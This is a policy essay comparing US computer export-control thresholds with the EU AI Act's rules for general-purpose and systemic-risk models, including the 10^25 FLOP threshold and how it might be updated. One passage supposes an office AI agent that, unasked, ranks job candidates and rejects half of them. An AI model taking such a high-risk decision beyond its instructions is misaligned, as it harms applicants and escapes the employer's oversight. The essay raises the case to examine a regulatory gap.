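The 1996 limits relied on a Stanford University study that classed machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS as uncontrollable and predicted that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be too by 1997. GAO's 1998 review found no empirical evidence for either claim. The study was also supposed to assess what countries of concern could do with the computers, but the researchers could not get the data from the government. Officials could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, when the study had classed anything below 4,000 as already uncontrollable. The new limits cut the number of computer export licences the government issued from 395 in fiscal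 year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

In 1999 GAO reported that the president's first report to Congress had covered two of the three required subjects but discussed the economic importance of the computer industry instead of the third, the effect on national security. The president's report also didn't define its key terms, so GAO could not assess the justification for the new levels. The next year GAO found that the president's August 2000 report mentioned 22 military applications, while a government-sponsored study had listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS.

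The 190,000 limit was based on a wrong forecast. The president's report named ten companies that it said would be selling 32-chip Itanium servers in early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one, Unisys, was making such a machine by May, and that several others had no plans to. Industry representatives had told officials that these servers would flood the market, and the Commerce Department had not commissioned the formal study that could have checked this. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the US military's computing needs. A government that updates a threshold from industry forecasts can evidently set it too high, and the companies supplying these forecasts had an obvious interest in a high limit.

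None of this proves that the limits were too high. The State Department accepted that the 2002 report had gaps but still agreed with its conclusion, because buyers could get the same computing power by linking smaller machines.

### When a higher number stops helping

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers, linked by a network and software, that work on parts of the same problem at the same time. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had already built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy, when the limit was 28,000. A photograph in the report shows a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which computers needed a licence.

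The thresholds failed in two separate ways. One was that the old limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers fell behind the market. Officials raised it, and the rule once again separated unusual machines from ordinary ones. With faster procedures, they could have raised it sooner.

Clustering made MTOPS a poor basis for export limits, because the metric rated each machine separately and buyers could combine as many as they liked. If the limit were 28,000, a buyer could legally import several computers rated at 24,000 and exceed it by linking two or three of them. Raising the limit to 50,000 would let the buyer link more powerful machines, and lowering it enough to prevent clustering would mean licensing ordinary desktop computers.

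MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single machine's performance. It depended mainly on a processor's clock speed and ignored, for example, how quickly data could move between the processor and memory. In 1997, a group of government, industry and academic experts found that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. A better formula could fix this problem, but no formula for rating individual machines could account for clusters.

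(AI laws based on training compute avoid this particular trap, since the count is the same however many machines share the work, although the inference compute they leave out raises a similar problem.)

Experts suggested several replacements to GAO, including two that would have updated automatically. Sandia National Laboratory outlined a scheme in which the Commerce Department would check every six months which chips had entered mass production, then set the limit at a multiple of one chip's performance. Other experts wanted to use the public list of the world's 500 fastest computers and control any computer fast enough to be on it. A government official objected that a limit based on sales had nothing to do with national security. That is true, but much the same criticism applied to the administration's manual revisions.

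Three weeks after GAO's report, Clinton raised the limit to 85,000, and this time the official explanation mentioned clusters. GAO had listed such an increase as an option, but it comes close to abandoning export controls, since it restricts only computers that buyers cannot already build for themselves.

Some in the government doubted that clusters had made the controls ineffective. Experts at Los Alamos National Laboratory said that a cluster was easier to build than to run, because without a manufacturer's software people had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match the overall performance of the stand-alone machines that US companies sold. The State Department thought they were equivalent for the vast majority of purposes. Both could be right about 2001, but clusters were catching up, and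 by 2006 Chinese clusters made from ordinary parts were on the list of the 500 fastest computers.

### Weighted teraflops

Replacing the metric took far longer than raising the threshold. Congress had written MTOPS into the 1997 law, and in 2002 the Commerce Department told GAO that it could not drop the measure unless the law changed. An attempt to repeal the law's computer provisions failed in the House in May 2003, by 217 votes to 207. In December 2005 the Wassenaar countries agreed on a new formula, and the administration adopted it in April 2006 after sending Congress the usual report. The U.S. Code's *50 U.S.C. · Chapter 56* lists no amendment to the relevant section after October 2000, so the administration apparently decided it could change the metric under existing law after all.

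The new unit is the weighted teraflop. A teraflop is one trillion floating-point operations per second. The exporter takes each processor's peak speed on high-precision arithmetic, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once, get a weight of 0.9, and all others get 0.3. With the limit at 0.75, a vector machine needs a licence above

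0.75 / 0.9 ≈ 0.83 teraflops,

and any other machine above

0.75 / 0.3 = 2.5 teraflops.

Under the 2006 formula, a vector supercomputer reaches the export limit at a third of the raw speed of a machine built from ordinary processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the reasons. The old measure, MTOPS, counted the short, low-precision operations that cheap chips perform for multimedia, which overstated the chips' usefulness for science by up to a factor of two. It also treated machines built from ordinary processors much like specially built vector machines, which officials considered far more valuable for national security. The new formula corrected both faults, and exporters found it easier to calculate.

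It did not bring clusters back under control. The bureau set the level at 0.75 partly because Chinese builders had already reached that performance with ordinary parts. In effect, it gave up on controlling computing power in general and concentrated on a small class of special-order machines that buyers could not easily assemble themselves. This was probably the most that a rule about individual computers could still do. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the report to Congress had not fully covered the three required subjects.

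The new threshold also became outdated. The Wassenaar countries agreed to raise it in December 2009, but the president's report did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The Wassenaar countries raised it again in 2015.

While rewriting its regulations in 2006, the bureau also found an obsolete exemption. It spared computers of up to 500 MTOPS an extra licence review, which made sense when the national security controls started at 260. In 1998 the starting point rose to 2,000, leaving no computers for the exemption to cover. Officials raised the main level several more times over the next eight years and overlooked the 500 MTOPS limit each time.

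## How general-purpose AI was added to the EU AI Act during its passage

EU lawmakers had to add a whole category to their AI law while they were still negotiating it, whereas until 2006 the American officials who kept raising the export limit only had to change a number. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, in which the member states' governments sit, and the elected European Parliament then had to agree on a final text. The Commission's draft had no rules for general-purpose AI, but the law they agreed on in December 2023 had a separate chapter on it. The drafts in between took quite different approaches.

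### A law about uses

The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed heavy duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Companies offering chatbots only had to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine, and most other AI systems had no new duties.

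The drafters knew the technology would change. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) calls AI "a fast evolving family of technologies", and the proposal let the Commission update the list of programming techniques that counted as AI and the list of high-risk uses. Those updates would have covered a new technique, or a new use in one of the listed areas, but not a product that wasn't designed for a particular use.

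The duties depended on the use intended by a system's provider, the company that puts it on the market under its own name. As Almada and Radu noted, the duties therefore fell on whoever built a product on a general model. A small firm selling recruitment software built on another company's language model, for example, would have had to check the quality of the training data without necessarily knowing what that data was. The model's developer knew, but had no duties because it never intended the model for recruitment.

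Since 2020, OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3, a language model that could write, translate and answer questions, so this was not just a failure to predict the future.

### The Council's general-purpose systems

The Council's presidency rotates between governments every six months, and Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic redrafted the text in turn. The French added a definition of general-purpose AI systems, which the governments discussed on 17 May 2022, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the product that made these models famous. The Council had therefore settled most of its approach before the release.

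Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) compares the competing texts. The Council's version defines a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends "to perform generally applicable functions", such as recognising speech, answering questions or translating. This definition still depended on the provider's intention, even though the problem was that the provider had no specific purpose in mind.

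Some of the high-risk requirements would apply to a general-purpose AI system that might be put to a high-risk use, but not immediately. The Council of the EU (2022) said in a press release that the Commission would first consult, assess the impact and then adapt the requirements to these systems through an implementing act, which is a detailed rule made under an existing law. The Council wanted this rule to reflect what was technically feasible and how the market had developed. A provider could avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided that it did so in good faith.

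Two industry groups objected to this for different reasons. BusinessEurope, which represents employers' federations, said that broad regulation of general-purpose AI contradicted the law's risk-based logic. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected to legislators letting the Commission set the requirements, given how serious the consequences for companies could be.

The Council's method would have kept the rules more up to date because the Commission would have written them later, but nobody could have known what they required until then.

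### Parliament's foundation models

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, after half a year in which millions of people had used ChatGPT. Its text regulated AI models themselves, even before anyone built a product on them. The European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023) defines a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Researchers at Stanford University had coined the term "foundation model" in August 2021, four months after the Commission published its proposal.

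Parliament's main reason was that companies that build on a model, like the recruitment firm, have no control over its development and little bargaining power against its developer. It therefore wanted the developer to carry a fair share of the duties. Parliament also acknowledged "significant uncertainty as to the way foundation models will evolve" and noted that outside auditors did not yet have established methods for checking these models.

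The duties were still extensive. Before release, a developer would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts where appropriate. It would have had to vet its training data, test the model throughout development, limit energy use, write documentation for its customers, run a quality management system, and register the model in an EU database. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have had to guard against unlawful content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

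All this applied to every foundation model, whatever its size, including free and open-source ones. Parliament defined "large training runs" as those that need computing resources "above a very high threshold", but did not give a number for the threshold.

### The compromise of December 2023

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy pressed for self-regulation through codes of conduct instead of binding duties on foundation models. Spain, which held the Council's presidency, had to find a text that both these governments and Parliament could accept. Its draft of 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), put light duties on all general-purpose AI models and heavier ones on a small group with "systemic risk". Companies would help write codes of practice that provided the detail.

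The draft defined a general-purpose AI model as one that can "competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks". The final law defines it as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Within a year, the test had changed from what the provider intended to what the model can do, which suits this technology much better.

Negotiators reached agreement on 9 December, and the final law differs from the November draft in several ways. The draft presumed that a model posed systemic risk if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP, and the law lowered this threshold to 10^25. The draft also presumed that a model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU had a significant impact on the market, which was enough to make it a systemic-risk model. In the law, such an impact is only one of the criteria that the Commission weighs when it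 designates a model. The law also requires model evaluations only for systemic-risk models, whereas the draft required them for all general-purpose models.

The law also dropped the rest of the Council's approach. Under the November draft, if people could use a general-purpose system directly for a high-risk purpose, its provider had to declare that use and meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements, which the Commission would write within 18 months.

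| Date | Text | What the special rules covered | Where to find the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | no special rules | |
| December 2022 | Council position | general-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses | later implementing acts |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | all foundation models | the law itself |
| November 2023 | Presidency draft | all general-purpose models, a systemic-risk tier, and general-purpose systems with high-risk uses | codes of practice and implementing acts |
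| June 2024 | Final Act | all general-purpose models and a systemic-risk tier | codes of practice, later standards |

### From first draft to enforcement

The Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024 and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce them. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a company just for refusing to provide information.

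From the first draft to enforcement took

21 April 2021 to 2 August 2026 = 5 years, 3 months and 12 days.

In the hypothetical timeline earlier, the text was five and a half years old when it began to apply in the follower jurisdiction. The EU took nearly that long with its own law.

The model chapter was much newer than the rest of the law. Counting from the draft of 28 November 2023, its text was two years and eight months old when enforcement began. Adding the chapter so late caused the negotiators a lot of trouble, but it roughly halved the age of the rules most likely to go out of date. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, by which time the rules will be a year older.

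### The duties that resulted

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the provider of any general-purpose AI model has four main duties:

- keep technical documentation on the model and its training, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
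- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two, under certain conditions, unless the model has systemic risk.

The provider of a systemic-risk model must also evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. It must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the test for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes clear that the model will meet it.

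This list drops the duties in Parliament's version to vet training data, run a quality management system and register every model. It also limits the duty to reduce risks before release to the top tier. The recruitment firm is still better off than in 2021, since it can at least demand information from the developer.

### Detail outside the law

None of this specifies how thoroughly to test a model or how much a summary must contain. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for providers of systemic-risk models. Companies that follow the safety chapter write down in advance which risks they would not accept, test for them, and report the results to the Commission. They must all consider four risks: loss of human control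 over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the law and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. The article reproduced in EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models* lets providers of systemic-risk models rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published". A harmonised standard is a technical specification from a European standards body, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. The November 2023 draft gave approved codes the same effect, but the final law did not.

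No such standard is close to completion. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models. For now the code serves in place of standards, but it does not give the legal protection they would.

The other supplement is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began. The Act's definition gives a company no simple way to check whether its model is general-purpose, so the guidelines supply one. A model generally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose that figure as typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the rule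 of thumb from earlier, it implies

10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13,

or about 17 trillion tokens.

The compute figure is only an indication. A model trained with ten times as much compute does not count as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a weather model does not meet the test at all. Companies commented on a lower figure in a consultation that opened in April 2025. The Commission then raised it because the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them only for research. The revision took less than three months, half the time American presidents once had to wait after reporting a new notice level to Congress.

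The Commission can move this fast because the guidelines are not legally binding, though in practice they bind the Commission itself. They state how it will enforce the law, and it promises to review them as technology changes. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, and it might disagree with the Commission. A company that relies on the 10^23 figure is probably safe from the Commission but has no guarantee.

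### Whether the Act covers AI agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. A company usually builds one by connecting a general-purpose model to software that lets it browse the web, run programs or send messages, and that returns the results so the model can choose the next step. When negotiators settled the Act's chapter on general-purpose models in late 2023, most people used these models as chatbots that answered one question at a time. The Act has no separate rules for agents.

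The Act can apply to agents. The Commission's 2021 definition of an AI system referred to "human-defined objectives", which might have excluded an agent that sets its own sub-goals. Parliament replaced this with "explicit or implicit objectives" and added "varying levels of autonomy", and both phrases are in the final law. In October 2022, a note from the Czech presidency of the Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), also added a clarification that people give AI systems their final objectives but that the systems might set intermediate ones themselves.

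The model duties also still apply when someone turns the model into an agent. The November 2023 draft listed only size, training cost and benchmark results as grounds for designating a systemic-risk model. The final law added the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. Under the code's safety chapter, companies should likewise consider tools and autonomy when they assess risks. So if a leading company's model could break into computer networks when left unattended, the company already has to test for that and address the risk. An agent that a company sells for screening job applicants is subject to the same rules as any other recruitment system.

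The argument that the Act leaves gaps mostly concerns what happens after the model's release. Suppose an employer tells a general office agent to fill a vacancy. The agent writes an advertisement, collects the applications, then decides to rank the candidates and reject half of them. Ranking candidates is a high-risk use, but the agent's provider sold it for office work and the employer never asked for a ranking. Under the Act, someone who changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes responsible as its provider. That rule works if the employer ordered the ranking, but it is much less clear whether it applies when the agent chose to rank the candidates itself.

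The provisions the negotiators dropped would have helped here, since they covered any general-purpose system, such as an office agent, that people could use directly for a high-risk purpose. Dropping those provisions made sense for chatbots, whose users mostly decide for themselves what to do with an answer.

Another gap concerns companies that build agents on other companies' models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Giving a model a web browser, a memory and a bank account uses no training compute, though it may change what the model can do far more than extra training would. The original developer has to consider such uses if its model is classified as having systemic risk. Otherwise, nobody has a duty under the Act's chapter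 on general-purpose models to assess the risks of combining the model with these tools.

The Commission could close part of this gap by revising its guidelines, but not all of it. It can add high-risk uses only within the eight areas the Act already lists, such as employment and education. Adding uses outside those areas requires Parliament and the Council to amend the Act. Austria complained about this limit when the Council adopted the law. Its statement, in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), gave virtual assistants as an example of products the Commission could not add even if it found them dangerous.

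The Act seems to provide better coverage of the most dangerous things an agent might do than of the ordinary ones. Companies with the most capable models must already look for catastrophic risks, wherever they arise. Protection against harmful behavior by an office agent comes mainly from the high-risk rules. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed those rules until December 2027 for recruitment and the other listed areas.

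### Which version a follower copied

Other governments were watching throughout. The Council wrote in its timeline that the Act "can set a global standard", and the Spanish presidency expected the new AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to become an international reference point. But for most of this period, other governments had no settled text to refer to.

A government that copied the draft Act in 2021 or early 2022 would have had no rules on general-purpose AI. One that copied the Council's position a year later would have needed its own regulator to write the rules that the Council had left to the Commission. One that copied Parliament's text in the summer of 2023 would have put a long list of duties on every university that released a foundation model, when the EU was about to drop most of those duties. Even the draft of 28 November had a compute threshold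 ten times as high as the final law's.

The wording of a copied law can help date the text it was copied from, as "that subscriber" did for Malaysia's signature law. "General-purpose AI system" points to the Council's text, and "general-purpose AI model" points to the final months of negotiation. "Foundation model" is weaker evidence because engineers everywhere use the term.

A jurisdiction that waits for the finished law avoids the problem of dates, but if it translates only the Act, it will miss the code and the guidelines, which contain much of what European companies actually follow. It could adopt the code as well, which might work because the largest developers already follow it. But someone would have to keep that copy current too. And if the jurisdiction translated the article on codes word for word, its law would allow companies to use a code until the publication of a European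 standard that the Commission has not yet requested.

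## The EU's 10^25 threshold and the power to update it

The AI Act's heaviest duties for model developers depend largely on whether a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Negotiators settled on that threshold in December 2023, and three years later it has not changed, although the Commission can update it without a new law and experts and governments have urged it to.

### How Article 51 classifies models

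Under the current text of *Article 51*, which the European Commission publishes online, a general-purpose model becomes a systemic-risk model if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a formal warning from a panel of independent scientists.

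Companies and regulators have no agreed test for high-impact capabilities, so the Act has a shortcut. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is just over the threshold. The company must notify the Commission, but it can also send evidence that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The European Commission explains the terms in its answers to common questions. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold and end only if the Commission accepts the argument. Safeguards generally don't help the company's case, because they reduce a model's risks without changing its classification.

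A company whose model stays below the 10^25 threshold does not have to notify anyone or follow the extra rules unless the Commission designates the model. Once its model is designated, the company must wait six months and have new evidence before it can ask for a reassessment, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Although the Act's formal test is capability, the compute count therefore determines whether the extra rules apply to most companies.

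*Article 52*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a list or announced that it has designated any model below the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how many models the heavier duties cover.

Which models exceed the threshold also depends on what compute companies have to count. Many developers train models partly on synthetic data, which other models generate. The Commission's guidelines require a company to count the compute it used to generate such data, unless the data is publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. The Commission could move some models above or below the threshold by changing a rule like this one, even if the threshold itself stayed the same.

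### The power to change the number

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold. The Commission uses delegated acts to amend parts of an EU law under powers the law gives it. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. This waiting period is close to the 60 and 180 days that American presidents had to wait before a new notice level for computer exports took effect.

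"Shall" makes this a duty, but only "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The Commission judges when an update is necessary, and the Act sets no date. In questions and answers that were online in March 2025, the Commission wrote that it "may" update the threshold, but in later answers it wrote that it "shall" when necessary.

The paragraph gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might justify a change. Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But more efficient hardware makes huge training runs affordable to more companies, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leading developers.

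On balance, the legal text supports raising the threshold, since the Act ties high-impact capabilities to the most advanced models, and the best models keep improving. The March 2025 answers also support this, since they describe updates as a way to keep singling out the most advanced models. But the Commission's later answers base the number on the potential of a model trained with this much compute to significantly affect the EU market, through its reach or through harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The model would still have that potential after a competitor trained a larger one.

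A country that copied the threshold without this power would have to amend its law every time it wanted a different number.

### How far training runs have grown

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training compute for notable AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, as developers used more chips, used better chips and trained for longer. At that rate compute doubles every five to six months, whereas the American export limit on computers doubled about every 15 months.

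From the political agreement on 9 December 2023 to the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026 is about 2.65 years. If growth continued at the same rate, compute rose over that period by a factor of between

4^2.65 ≈ 39 and 5^2.65 ≈ 71.

So the largest training runs would have grown roughly 40- to 70-fold while the threshold stood still.

The threshold was already below the frontier at the start. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in December 2023, with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. If training compute grew 40- to 70-fold from there, the largest training run of August 2026 would use 200 to 350 times the threshold.

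That is an extrapolation. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP ends in mid-2025, so it can be used to check only the first half. The largest model on the list is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, with an estimated training compute of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about nine times the figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released 14 months earlier, whereas the trend implied a factor of five to seven.

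Without Grok-3, though, growth looks much slower. The next largest figure is 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, an estimate Epoch AI labels speculative. That is only three times the figure for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from nearly a year and a half earlier, whereas the trend would have given seven to ten times. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, barely above the 2023 figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Many of these figures are rough because companies often publish too little for a direct calculation. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

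Whatever the exact growth rate, the largest training run is at least 46 times the threshold. Grok-3 reached that level in early 2025, and at least one company has probably trained a larger model since.

### Why the counts of models disagree

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it thinks exceeded 10^25, and it could not rule out another 22. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed the extra duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes their statement.

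These numbers conflict less than they appear to, because the experts were counting companies. Twelve companies developed the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and several of them, including Chinese companies, may not offer their models in Europe. The experts' assumption was still about right in mid-2025, but they worried about the near future, citing estimates of hundreds of models within a few years.

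The legal count also differs from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI leaves out variants that developers make by further training a model already on its list. The Commission similarly treats all versions that one company develops from the same large training run as one model, whatever the company calls them. But Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately, although it thinks they probably build on an existing model, and the Commission might count them together with that model. The list also includes three video generators, which may not be general-purpose models, and one Meta model that was still in training.

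Most models on Epoch AI's list fall under the grace period for older models, which lasts until August 2027. Later versions count as the same model, so the grace period can also cover a version that a company releases today if it descends from an old enough training run.

| Source | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 33, and 22 uncertain | models known to the public by mid-2025, worldwide |
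| Future of Life Institute | 5 to 15 | providers, as the code's drafters assumed in July 2025 |
| European Commission | no published figure | models on the EU market, with all versions from one training run counted once |

### A forecast to 2028

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the most detailed forecast for the EU's threshold. Kumar and Manning fitted it to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's collection of notable models, which includes models that were, for example, highly cited, very expensive or widely used. They left out 2024 because models tend to reach the database some months late.

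Their forecast starts from the total compute available for AI. One analysis of chip supply implied growth of 3.4-fold a year, and recent training runs implied 6.3-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one:

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1.

They then assumed that companies would use 40% of this compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years, with the rest going to research and to running models for customers. Next, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following past patterns. In 2023, for instance, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They drew models at random in each size range until they had used up its compute.

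The median estimate was 165 released models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025. The estimated range, 103 to 306, is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true number.

The number of new models above the threshold also rises each year because of how developers divide their compute. In the historical data, models ten times as large receive, as a group, about ten times as much compute, so each tenfold range of size contains roughly the same number of models. If developers release ten models a year in each range, ten new models a year exceed the threshold when the largest run is ten times the threshold, and thirty do when it is a thousand times the threshold, because three ranges then lie above it. With the largest run growing four- to fivefold a year, another range moves above the threshold every 17 to 20 months.

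Kumar and Manning warn that the forecast is not a count of models under the Act. It may be too high because it includes models that companies release only outside the EU and some that came out before the duties began. It may also be too low because the database misses less prominent models and companies that modify someone else's model can take on duties of their own. Their choice of weights was also subjective. But most of these problems would change when the threshold covers a hundred models, and probably not whether it eventually does.

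### Raise it or lower it

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and having the regulator review it twice a year with help from technical experts. They wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which released it in October 2025 in a collection meant to help put the Act into practice (Joint Research Centre, 2025). The recommendation is their own and not the Commission's.

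Their reason is that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They think a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that the regulator can examine those properly. Each review would cover how many models exceed the threshold, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient training has become.

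They also acknowledge good reasons to lower it. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third every year (an invented rate, but not an extreme one). By August 2026 a developer could match a 10^25 model of December 2023 with

10^25 / 3^2.65 ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

A regulator would have to lower the threshold to about 5 × 10^23 to cover every model as capable as that 2023 model. It would have to raise the threshold 40- to 70-fold, to between 4 × 10^26 and 7 × 10^26, to keep it at the same ratio to the largest training run. These two thresholds differ by a factor of about a thousand, and better data on efficiency would not bring them much closer. The regulator has to decide whether the rule is meant to cover dangerous capabilities, whoever has them, or to provide an early look at what the leading companies have built.

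Erben and colleagues give two further reasons for raising the threshold. A capability can become less dangerous as people learn to defend against it, sometimes with the help of other AI models, and the regulator can examine only a limited number of models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reported at least 324 models that were likely above 10^23, so a threshold of 5 × 10^23 would probably cover many of them.

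Capacity is a real constraint in Brussels. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported. The chairs of the code's safety chapter had called for 100. With 165 models to watch, each of the 36 would be responsible for four or five. The Commission plans to rely partly on outside scientists and specialist safety firms, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*

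Still, a staff shortage is a weak reason to exempt a model that deserves scrutiny, because the Act requires companies to do most of the testing themselves and the regulator can choose which reports to read first.

In 2025, a threshold of 10^26 would have applied the heavier duties to only two to ten of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, fewer than Erben and colleagues seem to have wanted. Epoch AI estimates compute for 25 of the models, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26. Some of the eight without an estimate may be as well.

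If Epoch AI's central projection is right, the proposed threshold of 10^26 will cover more than the 10 to 20 models it was meant for by the start of 2027, a little over a year after the study came out. That projection has about 30 notable models above 10^26 by then, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI's cautious scenario has about 10 at the start of 2027, and its aggressive one has about 80. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2028 is 81.

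The twice-yearly review matters more than the new number because a tenfold increase makes up for 17 to 20 months of growth. By October 2025, growth since the political agreement had already offset the whole proposed increase. Erben and colleagues say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, and they suggest ways to make the threshold adjust automatically.

### Three years without an update

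*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to ease the burden on their own companies. The only European company on Epoch AI's list is Mistral, based in Paris. Its two listed models, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25, are both above the current threshold and far below 10^26.

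Like the two governments, Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher and one of the experts who led the drafting of the code, supported revising the threshold. He also supported giving companies a way to contest their classification. The code's chairs wrote that the threshold may have been appropriate when the Act passed but might soon cover far more than the most advanced models. The revision had support both from people who wanted lighter regulation and from people who wanted closer attention to the most dangerous models.

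The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025 about updating the threshold. It preferred to keep the update separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. This made sense because a delegated act doesn't require negotiations over a new text.

In February 2026 a review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In the same note, work on the criteria for systemic risk was moved to a list of lower priorities, though it was unclear whether that meant dropping it for the year. Those criteria matter most for models below the threshold, where the Commission must justify each designation.

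By April the Commission still had not committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models were likely to pass the 2023 threshold in the coming months.

The EU amended the Act that summer, mainly to postpone and simplify other parts of it. The Commission's online text incorporates those changes as of 27 July 2026 and marks none in Article 51. In late November the page still gave 10^25. Enforcement had begun by then with the threshold unchanged. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

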